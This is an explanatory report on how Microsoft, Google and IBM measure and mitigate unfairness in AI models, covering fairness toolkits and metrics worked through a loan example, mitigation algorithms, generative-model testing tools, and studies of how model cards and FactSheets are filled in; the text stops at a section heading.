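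Fairlearn's emphasis on measurement came from working with industry. According to the project's *About Us* page, Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research started it in 2018 as code to accompany a paper on a mitigation algorithm for yes-or-no decisions. When he and his colleagues took it to industry, they found that reducing unfairness in such models was "a relatively rare use case". Practitioners more often needed to assess a model for unfairness, and many of their models predicted quantities or ranked items.

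Google divides the work among several tools. One of them, the What-If Tool, lets a user load a dataset and a model built with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and explore them in an interactive display. Google's *The What-If Tool* (2018) presents it as a replacement for writing one-off code to probe a model, which non-programmers can't do. For example, a user can raise an applicant's income to see whether the model's decision changes, or find the most similar applicant who got the opposite decision.

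Fairness Indicators computes metrics by group for models that sort cases into two or more classes. Google built it to handle large datasets. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* guide explains that many existing tools struggled with such datasets and that Google needed ones that could work on "billion-user systems". Neither of these tools retrains a model. For that, Google published TensorFlow Model Remediation, a library with two training techniques.

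Only Fairlearn still gets regular releases. The project has had independent governance since 2021, and its website lists nine maintainers, including Dudík. IBM handed AIF360 to LF AI, a foundation that hosts open-source AI projects, in July 2020. As of June 2026, the newest version of AIF360 on the package index Anaconda was 0.6.1, from April 2024. Fairness Indicators' code changed as recently as April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, but Google's TensorFlow team had archived Model Remediation by September 2025. Model Remediation's code last changed in March 2023, a month before Google announced the second of the library's two techniques.

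### Four metrics and one loan model

Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and somebody knows for certain who would repay. The bank's model makes these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved by the model | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, and would repay | 54 | 28 |
| Approved, but would default | 6 | 2 |
| Selection rate (SR): share of all applicants approved | 60/100 = 0.60 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
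| True positive rate (TPR): share approved among those who would repay | 54/60 = 0.90 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate (FPR): share approved among those who would default | 6/40 = 0.15 | 2/60 = 0.03 |

Of the model's 14 mistakes in B, 12 are refusals of people who would have repaid, compared with 6 of its 12 mistakes in A. A team that compared only accuracy would miss this difference, because the model makes the right decision for 88 applicants in A and 86 in B.

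Four common metrics express the difference in a single number. The last column shows what they would be for a perfect model, one that approved everyone who would repay and nobody else:

| Metric | Formula | The bank's model | A perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | SR(A) − SR(B) | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Disparate impact ratio | SR(B) ÷ SR(A) | 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 | 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67 |
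| Equal opportunity difference | TPR(A) − TPR(B) | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | The larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap | The larger of 0.20 and 0.12 = 0.20 | 0 |

A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means that the groups are equal on that metric.

Fairlearn and AIF360 calculate these numbers slightly differently. Fairlearn compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so its differences are never negative and its ratios are never above 1. In AIF360, the user specifies which group is privileged, and the toolkit subtracts that group's rate from the other's. The parity difference for this model would therefore be −0.30 in AIF360.

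AIF360's average odds difference can hide a problem because it averages two signed numbers, the differences between groups in false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR). If group B's TPR were 0.10 lower than group A's and its FPR 0.10 higher, the metric would be zero, even though the model made more mistakes of both kinds in group B. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference would be 0.10. AIF360 also has a version that ignores the signs, which is safer for a team that reports only one number.

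### Why the metrics conflict

The perfect model still has a parity difference of 0.20. In both groups, it approves everyone who would repay and rejects everyone who would default, but it approves more people in A because more people in A would repay. As with the school's equal split of tutoring places, closing that gap without changing the number of loans would take loans from some people in A who would repay and give them to people in B who would default.

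Some algebra shows that this isn't a quirk of the example. If p is the share of a group who would repay, then

SR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a model has the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups, so that its equalized odds difference is zero. Then

SR(A) − SR(B) = (TPR − FPR) × (p(A) − p(B)) = (TPR − FPR) × 0.20

The parity difference can be zero only if TPR equals FPR. The model then approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay, so it doesn't help the bank tell them apart. So when groups repay at different rates, no useful model can achieve both kinds of equality.

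Bellamy and colleagues cite the public dispute between ProPublica, a news organisation, and Northpointe, whose program predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They describe it as fundamentally a disagreement about which fairness metric is right.

IBM's guidance, as Edwin Wenink's *AI Fairness 360* page summarises it, bases the choice of metric on which of two "worldviews" a team holds. The first, "we're all equal", is that the groups are in fact equally creditworthy, and the 60 and 40 come from prejudice or bad measurement. A team that believes this should use demographic parity difference or disparate impact. If the team instead believes "what you see is what you get", meaning that the records are a reasonably accurate picture of who repays, it should compare error rates, as the equalized odds metrics do.

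Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* notes that accurate records can describe an unjust situation. For example, group B may repay less often because employers pay its members less for the same work. Demographic parity might then be appropriate even with accurate data. Computing more metrics can't settle whether it is appropriate, since none of the three columns shows why the groups' repayment rates differ.

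The choice between equal opportunity and equalized odds depends on how much harm wrongly approving someone does. The developers suggest equal opportunity when extra false positives do much less harm than missed true positives. This fits free tutoring fairly well, because a pupil who didn't need help loses an hour. It fits loans less well, because a borrower who defaults can end up with debts and a ruined credit record.

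Many teams also want a pass mark, and the usual one is the "four-fifths rule", which a model passes if its disparate impact ratio is at least 0.8. The bank's model fails badly, but so does the perfect model. The rule comes from US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 is preliminary evidence of discrimination and courts still examine each case. Fairlearn's developers say the rule "has no validity" outside that setting, and worry that people whose models pass will feel legally safe when they aren't.

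### Before training: reweighing

Mitigation algorithms can intervene at three points: in the training data, in the training itself, or in the finished model's outputs. Reweighing, one of the original algorithms in AIF360, works on the data. It gives each training example a weight that depends on its group and its label (here, whether the person repaid):

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

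The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and repayment were unrelated. The bottom is how common it really is. If the bank trains a new model on the 200 applicants, half of them are in each group and half of them repay, so the top is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

| Combination | People | Actual share | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 60 | 0.30 | 0.25 ÷ 0.30 = 0.83 | 50 |
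| A, defaults | 40 | 0.20 | 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25 | 50 |
| B, repays | 40 | 0.20 | 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25 | 50 |
| B, defaults | 60 | 0.30 | 0.25 ÷ 0.30 = 0.83 | 50 |

During training, each person in B who repaid counts as 1.25 people, and each who defaulted counts as five-sixths of a person. In the weighted data, both groups repay half the time. The model is therefore less likely to treat membership of B, or a postcode where many members of B live, as a sign of risk.

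Reweighing doesn't change any records, and IBM suggests it when the team isn't allowed to alter the data. It works only with training methods that accept weights, and it doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. If people in group A have higher incomes, and people with higher incomes repay more often, a model trained on the weighted data can still approve a larger share of group A.

Reweighing also assumes that repayment ought to be unrelated to group. If the 60 and 40 figures are accurate, the weights will make the model worse at predicting who repays.

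### During training: exponentiated gradient

Fairlearn's best-known algorithm comes from the paper that Dudík's code accompanied. In it, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the problem of training a fair model into a series of ordinary training problems in which some decisions cost more than others. The team first chooses a fairness definition and a tolerance, for example that approval rates must be within 2 points of each other. The algorithm then repeats a short cycle:

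1. Train a model to minimise the total cost of its decisions. In the first round, every mistake costs 1.
2. Check the fairness rule. Suppose the model approves too many of A compared with B.
3. Add a charge for approving anyone in A and a discount for approving anyone in B, then train again. The charges rise by multiplication for as long as the gap stays too wide, hence "exponentiated".

The charges change the cut-off for approval. If an applicant will repay with probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p for approving her and p for refusing her, so without a charge the model should approve her if p is above 0.5. A charge of 0.2 in group A raises the expected loss of approval to 1 − p + 0.2, which is less than p only if p is above 0.6. A discount of 0.2 in group B lowers the cut-off to 0.4.

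This applies if the model's inputs include each applicant's group. If the bank leaves the group out, the penalties still affect training, but they can change the model's decisions only through features that differ between the groups, such as postcode.

The result is a mixture of the models from different rounds. Suppose A's approval rate is 4 points higher under one model and B's is 4 points higher under another. If the bank picks one of the two at random for each applicant, the rates are equal on average. But Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide acknowledges that the same data can then produce different decisions. An applicant whom the bank refuses could reapply the same day with identical details and get the loan, which would be hard to explain to a customer or a regulator. The toolkit does let the team see the probability of each decision.

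AIF360's users can run this algorithm too, because AIF360's version is a wrapper around Fairlearn's code.

Both techniques in Google's Model Remediation library also work during training. MinDiff adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + w × difference between the groups' scores

The "difference" compares the full distribution of scores in each group. The team chooses w, and a small value leaves the model nearly unchanged. A larger value brings the groups' scores closer together but lowers accuracy more.

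The other technique is for cases where the input itself contains the sensitive information. *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (Radharapu, 2023) gives the example of Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity and tended to give higher scores to comments with identity terms. The technique trains the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in the sensitive term, and penalises it when their scores differ. For example, "My neighbour is a gay dentist" should score the same as "My neighbour is a straight dentist". This aims to treat two near-identical cases equally, whereas the four metrics in the loan example compare averages over whole groups.

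### After training: moving the cut-off

A team that has bought its model may be unable to retrain it, but it can still change how it uses the model's scores. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer algorithm takes a finished model and the group column and finds a separate decision rule for each group.

Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and approves those above 0.5. To equalise the true positive rates, the algorithm lowers the cut-off for group B to 0.3. This lets in 20 more people, of whom 8 would repay and 12 would default. (All these numbers are invented, but people just below a cut-off usually are worse risks than people above it.) The bank now approves 50 people in B, including 36 of the 40 who would repay:

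| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TPR in group B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.20 | 0 |
| FPR in group B | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Correct decisions in group B | 86 | 82 |

All three differences shrink, but 12 more borrowers default, which is bad for the bank and quite possibly for those borrowers. If the bank then also wanted a parity difference of zero, it would have to approve another 10 people in B, and at most 4 of them would repay.

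The bank would also have to know each applicant's group when it made the decision, whereas reweighing and exponentiated gradient require this only during training. An American lender that openly used different cut-offs by race or sex would very likely break equal credit opportunity law, so lenders there may be unable to use the simplest of the algorithms, even though lending is the example toolkit tutorials use most often.

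Bellamy and colleagues tested AIF360's nine original algorithms on three public datasets, repeating each test on 25 random splits of the data. On census records, reweighing made the predictions much fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, which works after training by switching uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, also improved fairness but lost a lot of accuracy. Two other after-training methods, which aim at equalized odds, had almost no effect.

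The results also varied from one split of the data to the next, and the fairness metrics varied much more than accuracy did. The variation was greatest for the German credit records, the smallest dataset, with 1,000 people. A team with a dataset that small that tests once before mitigation and once after could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

### What the toolkits can't measure

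A real bank couldn't fill in the whole loan table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records would show the selection rates, and that 54 of 60 borrowers in A and 28 of 30 in B had repaid. It could compute demographic parity difference and disparate impact, but not equal opportunity or equalized odds. The repayment rates of 90% and 93% hint that people in B have to be slightly safer risks to get a loan, though a hasty reader might take them as a sign that the model favours B.

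The toolkits also depend on someone choosing the groups. The sample code in IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments*, a guide to one of its commercial products, compares applicants aged 25 and under with those aged 26 to 100. A model that treated pensioners badly could pass this test, because their results would be mixed with those of middle-aged applicants. If the data doesn't record people's group, a team may be tempted to guess it. TensorFlow's advice on image data warns against building a classifier for race or ethnicity, which aren't visual traits, and suggests labelling skin tone instead.

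Dividing the data into finer groups can reverse the result. Fairlearn's developers describe a study of Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, in which men were more likely than women to get in overall. When researchers looked at the 85 departments separately, only four were biased against women and six were biased against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. A bank might find the same thing if one group applied mostly for large loans. But finer groups are smaller, so a team that checks 85 of them will find some large gaps by chance.

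Most of the metrics and algorithms are for classification, where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, though Fairlearn has some support for models that predict a number, such as a credit limit. IBM warns, in guidance that Wenink quotes, that AIF360 "should only be used in a very limited setting". That setting is allocation or risk assessment, with well-defined protected attributes and some statistical idea of sameness. Even then, IBM calls the toolkit only a starting point for a wider discussion. In Microsoft's terms, this setting covers much of goal F2, on allocation, and almost nothing in F3, on stereotyping and demeaning outputs.

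A product can also remain unfair after a successful mitigation. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* says that the toolkit's algorithms come with mathematical guarantees about how close a metric will get to zero, but that "this does not mean that the results are fair." Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* adds that it may be better to intervene in data collection, or in monitoring after release, than in training. If the bank's model refuses good applicants in B because it has so little information on their income, the best remedy may be to ask them for a payslip.

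### Testing generative models

The companies have built different tools for models that generate text and images, because a chatbot's reply can't be checked against a recorded outcome, such as whether a loan was repaid. Microsoft's cloud platform for building AI applications includes a test for "hateful and unfair content". The user supplies prompts and the replies to them, and another language model rates the severity of each reply from 0 to 7 and gives a reason. In 2024, Microsoft also released PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that automates attempts to provoke bad outputs.

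IBM's Granite Guardian, a family of open models first released in 2024, works in a similar way. The user supplies a prompt or a reply, and the model answers yes or no to whether it contains a particular risk, such as "social bias". Google's nearest equivalent is ShieldGemma, also from 2024, which scores text for hate speech and harassment, among other things. Google has also reported how its open Gemma models perform on BBQ, an academic test in which the model answers questions about people from different groups. In many of the questions, the right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a biased model guesses the stereotype instead. BBQ is closer to the older toolkits because its questions have correct answers.

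The main difference between the tools is that AIF360 and Fairlearn measure gaps between groups, while Microsoft's, IBM's and Google's classifiers assess one piece of text at a time. Teams usually summarize the classifiers' results as the share of outputs that fail, but that average can hide differences between groups. Suppose a team tests 1,000 replies and the classifier flags 10, or 1%. If 50 of the replies were about a religious minority and 8 of those were flagged, the rate is 16% for that minority and about 0.2% for everything else. To notice this, the team would have to record which group each prompt concerned.

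The 16% could also be an error by the judge model. It scores text for hatefulness, much as Perspective API does, and may also score text as hateful just because it mentions a group. A person would need to read the eight replies to check, which wouldn't take long.

Judging outputs one by one misses some bias. If an image generator is asked for ten surgeons and produces ten men, each picture is harmless on its own, and the bias is visible only across the set. These classifiers also don't detect quality-of-service harm, such as a chatbot giving vaguer medical advice to people who write in imperfect English. To find that, a team would have to ask the same questions in fluent and imperfect English and compare the quality of the answers.

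The older metrics still work when a generative model makes a decision. If a chatbot approved or refused the bank's 200 applicants, the bank could put the answers into Fairlearn and compute the same selection rates as before. It could also change only the name on an application and see whether the answer changed.

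## What do factsheets and model cards record about fairness, and are they filled in?

A fairness metric doesn't help customers unless someone reports it to them. IBM's FactSheet, Google's model card and Microsoft's Transparency Note can all be used for this, but a team can publish a long document without saying how its model performs for different groups. We therefore need to check both whether the document exists and whether it contains a fairness evaluation, meaning measured results for groups of people. A warning that a model "may be biased" isn't an evaluation, though it may be useful.

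### IBM's questions for suppliers

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a form that the supplier of an AI service fills in for customers to read. The form covers the whole service because customers of a service such as an online speech translator never see the several models inside it. The supplier runs the tests itself, and publishing the results is voluntary.

IBM's researchers put the fairness questions under the heading of safety. They ask whether the supplier checked each dataset for bias, and what it did to make the data fair and representative. A supplier that did check should describe its method and report the results, such as differences in error rates between groups. If it then tried to reduce the bias, it should give the bias estimates from before and after, and say how other performance metrics changed. The researchers ask similar questions about the service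 itself. For example, if a bank equalised the true positive rates of its loan model and the model then made fewer correct decisions, the bank would have to disclose this to answer the questions fully.

The supplier can also answer "N/A" or "Proprietary". To limit selective reporting, however, the researchers let suppliers add test results to a FactSheet but not remove them, and required a new version for any change to the service. They also wanted the industry to agree on standard tests, because a supplier that picks its own metrics and conditions may pick flattering ones.

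A sample factsheet shows how the form works, using an invented company whose fingerprint reader unlocks doors at call centres. The company gives overall error rates and admits that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour. On fairness, it reports testing its own employees and other office workers in the building, who included men and women, younger and older adults, and people with a range of skin tones. It says it saw no systematic differences between these groups, but gives no figures to support this.

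Office workers are the wrong people to test if the known problem is with manual labourers. A call centre that hires former builders would want to know how often the door will stay shut for them, and it can't find out from this FactSheet, even though the supplier has answered the question. (The researchers say they would expect much more detail from a real supplier.)

### One model, two templates

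IBM later published a method for producing FactSheets. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, had by then helped to make them for nearly two dozen models and concluded that no single form suits everyone. They recommend that a dedicated team work through seven steps:

1. Ask the future readers what they need to know.
2. Ask the people who build and run the model what they could tell them.
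3. Draft a template.
4. Try filling it in.
5. Have the people who know the facts fill it in properly.
6. Ask the readers what is missing or confusing.
7. Repeat the process for other kinds of reader.

Several people contribute to each FactSheet. The business owner states the model's purpose and any limit on bias, and the data scientist describes the training and testing. A validator who didn't build the model may then test it on different data, and an engineer reports on the model once it is in use. This is good for fairness because the model's developer isn't the only person vouching for it.

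How much people write about fairness depends heavily on the template. The researchers' template for IBM's public catalogue of models had ten questions, and "bias" is a single word in the list of performance metrics under question 6. They then imagined a city using one of the catalogue's models to sort residents' photos of street damage, with an ethics board reviewing the service. They drafted a template for the board that calls for "all issues of possible bias and fairness", even if the training data contains no protected attributes. For example, crowded streets might make damage harder to detect, so repair crews might go more often to richer, emptier neighbourhoods, a problem that a developer completing the catalogue template would have little reason to consider.

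Object Detector is a real model with a real FactSheet. It finds 80 kinds of object in photographs, including people. Under "Bias", IBM describes an outside study of the training images, which found that image-captioning models sometimes got people's gender wrong. IBM warns that Object Detector might have related problems, notes that nobody has fully evaluated bias beyond gender, and advises users to do their own testing. The FactSheet reports no bias results for Object Detector itself. An obvious test would have been to check whether the model detects people equally often regardless of skin tone or wheelchair use.

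IBM tested robustness far more thoroughly than bias. It took 100 images, applied distortions such as blur and noise at five levels of severity, and plotted how much the model's answers changed. Even mild blur or noise cut the stability of the answers to about half. IBM was willing to run tests and publish unflattering results, so it may have done less on bias because a bias test requires photographs with reliable labels for the people in them, which are harder to produce than blurred images.

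### Google's model cards start from the groups

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a format whose main purpose is to report a model's results by group. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: basic facts about the model, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical issues, and any remaining warnings or advice.

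The "Factors" section of a model card is the most useful one for fairness. Developers list whatever could plausibly affect how well the model works, including groups of people, equipment such as the camera, and conditions such as the lighting. They then state which of these they tested and why they left out any others. The "Quantitative Analyses" section gives the results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.

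Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need to consider combinations of groups with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. The judges reasoned that because the company hired plenty of women and plenty of Black people, it couldn't be discriminating against Black women.

One of the researchers' two sample cards describes a smile-detection model they tested on photographs of celebrities. They list gender, age, race and skin type as relevant factors but report results only for gender and age, because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the others. The false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, is much higher for older men than for the other groups. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses their smiles more often.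 The researchers suggest using the model where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, such as in an app that picks out fun moments.

Model cards report several kinds of error, which helps readers see differences between groups that a single metric can miss. The bank's loan model has a false discovery rate of 10% in group A (6 of 60 approvals) and about 7% in group B (2 of 30), so a card with only that metric would suggest that the model is slightly more accurate for B. But the false negative rates are 10% in A and 30% in B, so the model turns away a much larger share of good applicants in B.

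The other sample card covers Perspective API's toxicity model. It compares versions 1 and 5 on artificial sentences with different identity terms swapped in. Version 1 did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated the terms much more equally. This is a proper fairness evaluation of a real product, but it covers comments *about* certain groups and doesn't show whether the model misjudges comments *by* them, for example because of dialect.

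Users of the first version noticed the problem and the developers reduced it, so the card documents the improvement but didn't cause it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that writing a card before launch might have helped the developers find the bias sooner, which is plausible, but the example can't show it. They acknowledge that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and suggest outside audits as well.

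### What Microsoft has to disclose

Microsoft requires a Transparency Note for any AI platform service it offers to outside customers. The team behind the service describes its capabilities, intended uses and limitations, the uses that call for extra care, and the settings that affect how well it works. The team also presents evidence of accuracy and explains how far that evidence applies to untested uses. It reviews the Note every year, or sooner if the service gains a new use or there is new information about its accuracy. Most of the fairness content is there because the Standard requires teams to publish certain gaps between groups.

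The three formats would lead to different disclosures about the same product. After retraining, the British dictation software got 95% of words right for southern English speakers, 93% for Scottish speakers and 91% for second-language speakers. The team allowed a maximum gap of 3 points.

In a model card, the team would report all three figures with their margins of error. In a Transparency Note, it would have to disclose the 4-point gap for second-language speakers but could omit the 2-point gap for Scottish speakers, which is within the limit. Microsoft asks only for "information" about such gaps, so a sentence without numbers might be enough. In IBM's original FactSheet, the team would have to answer detailed questions about error rates by group. The ten-question template has an entry for "bias" but doesn't specify what the team must write there.

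| | FactSheet (IBM) | Model card (Google) | Transparency Note (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI service or a single model | A single model | A platform service for outside customers |
| Who writes it | The supplier, with several roles contributing in the later method | Whoever releases the model | Microsoft's product team |
| Fairness content | Bias checks and their results, before and after any remedy; less in the short template | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Groups that may miss the team's minimum, gaps that may exceed its maximum, and justifiable factors |
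| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary as proposed | Required by Microsoft's own rules |

The model card is the best of these designs for a customer comparing two products, because developers are supposed to report the numbers whether or not they consider them a problem. It loses that advantage if developers leave the results section empty.

### How many models have a card, and what is in it

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, encourages anyone who uploads a model to add a model card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 (43%) had cards. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

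The team then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | The 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model and much less often how well it worked. Only 15.4% of the cards had an evaluation section, covering about 4,900 models, or one in fifteen on the site. Even these sections rarely included a fairness evaluation, because developers tended to report a single figure for the whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the format so that developers would break results down by group.

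Some developers did mention bias under "limitations", typically warning that a model built on BERT, an older language model from Google, might have inherited BERT's biases. That warning is reasonable, but a developer could write it without testing anything. The limitations sections also included many points unrelated to bias, such as the maximum length of text a model could process.

These figures are now dated. The number of models on Hugging Face was doubling every 22 weeks in 2022 and had passed 145,000 by March 2023. At the time, the share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling. The site also hosts a lot of work by hobbyists and students, so the count shows how far Google's format had spread, not how carefully Google, IBM or Microsoft document their own products.

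*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) examined a later and more select group, the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2023. Of these, 1,869 (93%) had a model card.

Gao and colleagues searched the model cards for words related to ethics, including "bias" and "fairness", and got 656 matches. They read a random sample of these and found that 36% were irrelevant, often because a word like "private" was used in an unrelated sense. That leaves roughly 420 cards, or 22% of the total, with anything about ethics. The share with measured results by group must be smaller, since a single sentence about possible misuse was enough to count.

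The researchers also collected model cards from GitHub, where about 140 of 173 discussed ethics. Those cards contained only about 40 distinct passages on the subject, because many projects used identical text. This may be because developers who build on someone else's model copy its card along with the code. But a copied passage is no evidence that the second developer thought about ethics or tested the new version.

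After removing duplicates, the team closely read 265 documents, a mix of model cards and some general project descriptions. Developers mostly wrote about risks in the model's behaviour and what people should or shouldn't use it for. They usually only outlined the risks, and seldom gave advice that another developer could use to reduce them.

### What developers write when someone hands them the form

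An IBM study done before most of these cards existed partly explains why developers leave out fairness, which counting documents can't show. In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) asked nine IBM developers to create a FactSheet for a model of their own, using a sample with 39 questions, three of which mentioned bias. Six of the nine later answered a ten-question version in one-hour sessions with a researcher, who then asked them to explain their answers.

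Most of the developers assumed that bias wouldn't be an issue for their model and wrote that the question wasn't applicable. When the researchers probed further, bias sometimes turned out to be a real possibility. Hind and colleagues attribute the oversight largely to developers not knowing how bias might show up in their work. Some participants were also uneasy about recording facts that might reflect badly on their data or testing. The researchers suspected that even developers who knew about bias metrics might just state that the data had no protected attributes, without looking for features, such as a postcode, that could stand in for one.

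These findings are more believable because they are unfavorable to IBM, where all seven authors worked. Nearly everyone in the study liked the idea of FactSheets but found them hard to write, and the six who tried the short version still called it difficult and slow.

A surprisingly large part of the difficulty was that people forgot what they had done. For one FactSheet, working out how a table of 1,000 rows had been transformed took several hours over two days, even with the help of the data scientist who had done it. A team that waits until release to write its documentation could easily lose track of a bias check in the same way.

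IBM seems to have learned from at least some of this. The ethics-board template that Richards and colleagues published the next year includes a fairness question that applies "even if there are no protected attributes in the training data", which rules out the excuse Hind and colleagues had described, but the catalogue template kept its one-word prompt.

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) found much the same with data documentation. In summer 2020 they interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, gave each a form to complete about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again. The form consisted of the 51 questions from "datasheets for datasets", a format that Microsoft's Standard also recommends for recording how well a dataset represents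 different groups.

Several of the questions are about fairness, including which demographic groups the data identifies, how they are distributed, and whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment, such as stereotyping. But the participants didn't connect the form with responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. One participant, who had trained to be their team's contact for responsible AI, still listed several other benefits first.

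Participants gave brief answers, and many answered the first part of a question but ignored the request for details that followed. Five answered with some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset shouldn't be used for. On the question about unfair treatment, one participant said they "cannot predict the future". Another objected to speculating about a dataset's impact on people and wanted to document only its approved uses. Most participants took the form to be about whether they were allowed to use the data, and gave much less thought to whether they should.

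The exercise was a somewhat unfair test of datasheets, as Heger and colleagues say. Gebru and colleagues, who designed the format, advise teams to adapt the questions and answer them as they work. These participants got all 51 questions at once in a 15-page Word document, with no real deadline and no customer who would read the answers. Ten of the 14 also chose datasets that change continuously, which the format wasn't designed for. So the study is better evidence of how people respond to an unfamiliar form than of what a team with years of practice would write.

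### Reflection or formality?

Supporters of documentation hope that writing it will make developers stop and think, and there is some evidence that it does. One of Heger and colleagues' participants found the questions thought-provoking and began applying them to other datasets. Another liked having colleagues consider such things "even if they don't know how to answer". But only a few people made these comments, shortly after a long exercise and to researchers who were obviously interested in documentation. The comments also don't show that anyone went on to test a model for bias.

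The evidence is better for people who *read* the documents. Heger and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher named Boyd asked data scientists and engineers to think aloud as they worked on a hypothetical task with a dataset. Participants who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than those who didn't. However, Boyd had written the datasheet herself, presumably well. The one-line answers from Heger's study, or an "N/A" from IBM's, would have given readers much less information.

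The evidence that documentation becomes a formality comes from what people wrote, which is generally stronger evidence than what they said about writing it. Developers marked bias as not applicable when it was applicable, gave the shortest answer that would pass, and published the same ethics text as dozens of other projects. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study said they could fill in a "minimal amount of information and still be okay".

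In both interview studies, though, people thought harder when someone asked a follow-up question. IBM's developers wrote "N/A" on the form, and the possibility of bias came up when a researcher probed. Heger's participants made the connection to responsible AI in conversation. This suggests that a document is more likely to prompt reflection if a colleague reviews the answers and can send them back, as the validator might in IBM's later method. Hind and colleagues proposed a software version, a "wizard" that asks developers further questions when they mark something as not applicable.

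Practitioners mostly wanted to write less. Heger's participants asked for tools that would fill in the answers automatically, and automation can get sections of model cards filled in. On Hugging Face in 2022, software had apparently written about 85% of the environmental-impact sections from a standard template, and hardly any card would have had such a section otherwise. But a program can insert an emissions figure without anyone thinking about emissions, and Heger and colleagues warn that automating the answers would conflict with the aim of making people reflect.

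For fairness, it probably makes sense to automate the calculations and leave the judgement to people. A program can calculate error rates for every group in the data and copy them into a model card, which would be a large improvement on an empty evaluation section. A person would still have to notice if the test set contained only office workers.

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on the effects of improving model cards. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for a batch of 16 models but showed no clear change for the other 26, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

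That is mild encouragement for developers who want people to use their models, but it isn't evidence about fairness, since the outcome was downloads and 40 minutes is hardly long enough to test a model group by group. More recently, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) lists documentation among the measures that companies increasingly adopt, but also finds that such measures often fit particular products poorly. A team with a language model, for example, would still have to decide which groups to include in the results table, and whether they are the people who use the model or the people it writes about.

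## Do the companies' own product teams follow the published rules?

Microsoft's product teams sent nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features to internal review in the year to June 2026, so a large number go through at least part of the required procedure. It is much harder to establish whether those products meet the company's fairness goals. Microsoft and Google describe their review processes at length but publish very little about how the reviewed products treat different groups. IBM's account of its process contains even fewer numbers.

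### Rules for employees, advice for everyone else

A binding rule here is one that a company imposes on its own staff and can enforce by holding back a product. Outside developers can copy or ignore the published rules.

| Company | Binds its own teams | Advice to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Standard, Impact Assessment, Transparency Notes for platform services | Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, Fairlearn |
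| Google | AI Principles, internal launch requirements | People + AI Guidebook, What-If Tool, Model Card Toolkit |
| IBM | Principles for Trust and Transparency, internal ethics review | Everyday Ethics for AI, FactSheets, AI Fairness 360 |

Some resources are optional for outside developers but required for the company's own teams. A hobbyist who uploads a model to Hugging Face can skip the model card, but Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists documentation in technical reports and model cards among the requirements for Google's own models.

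The Standard binds Microsoft's teams, but customers can't enforce it, and Microsoft alone decides whether a team has broken it. If dictation software keeps mishearing a Scottish user, she can complain, but she can't use the Standard to make Microsoft test the software on Scottish voices.

### How Microsoft checks its teams

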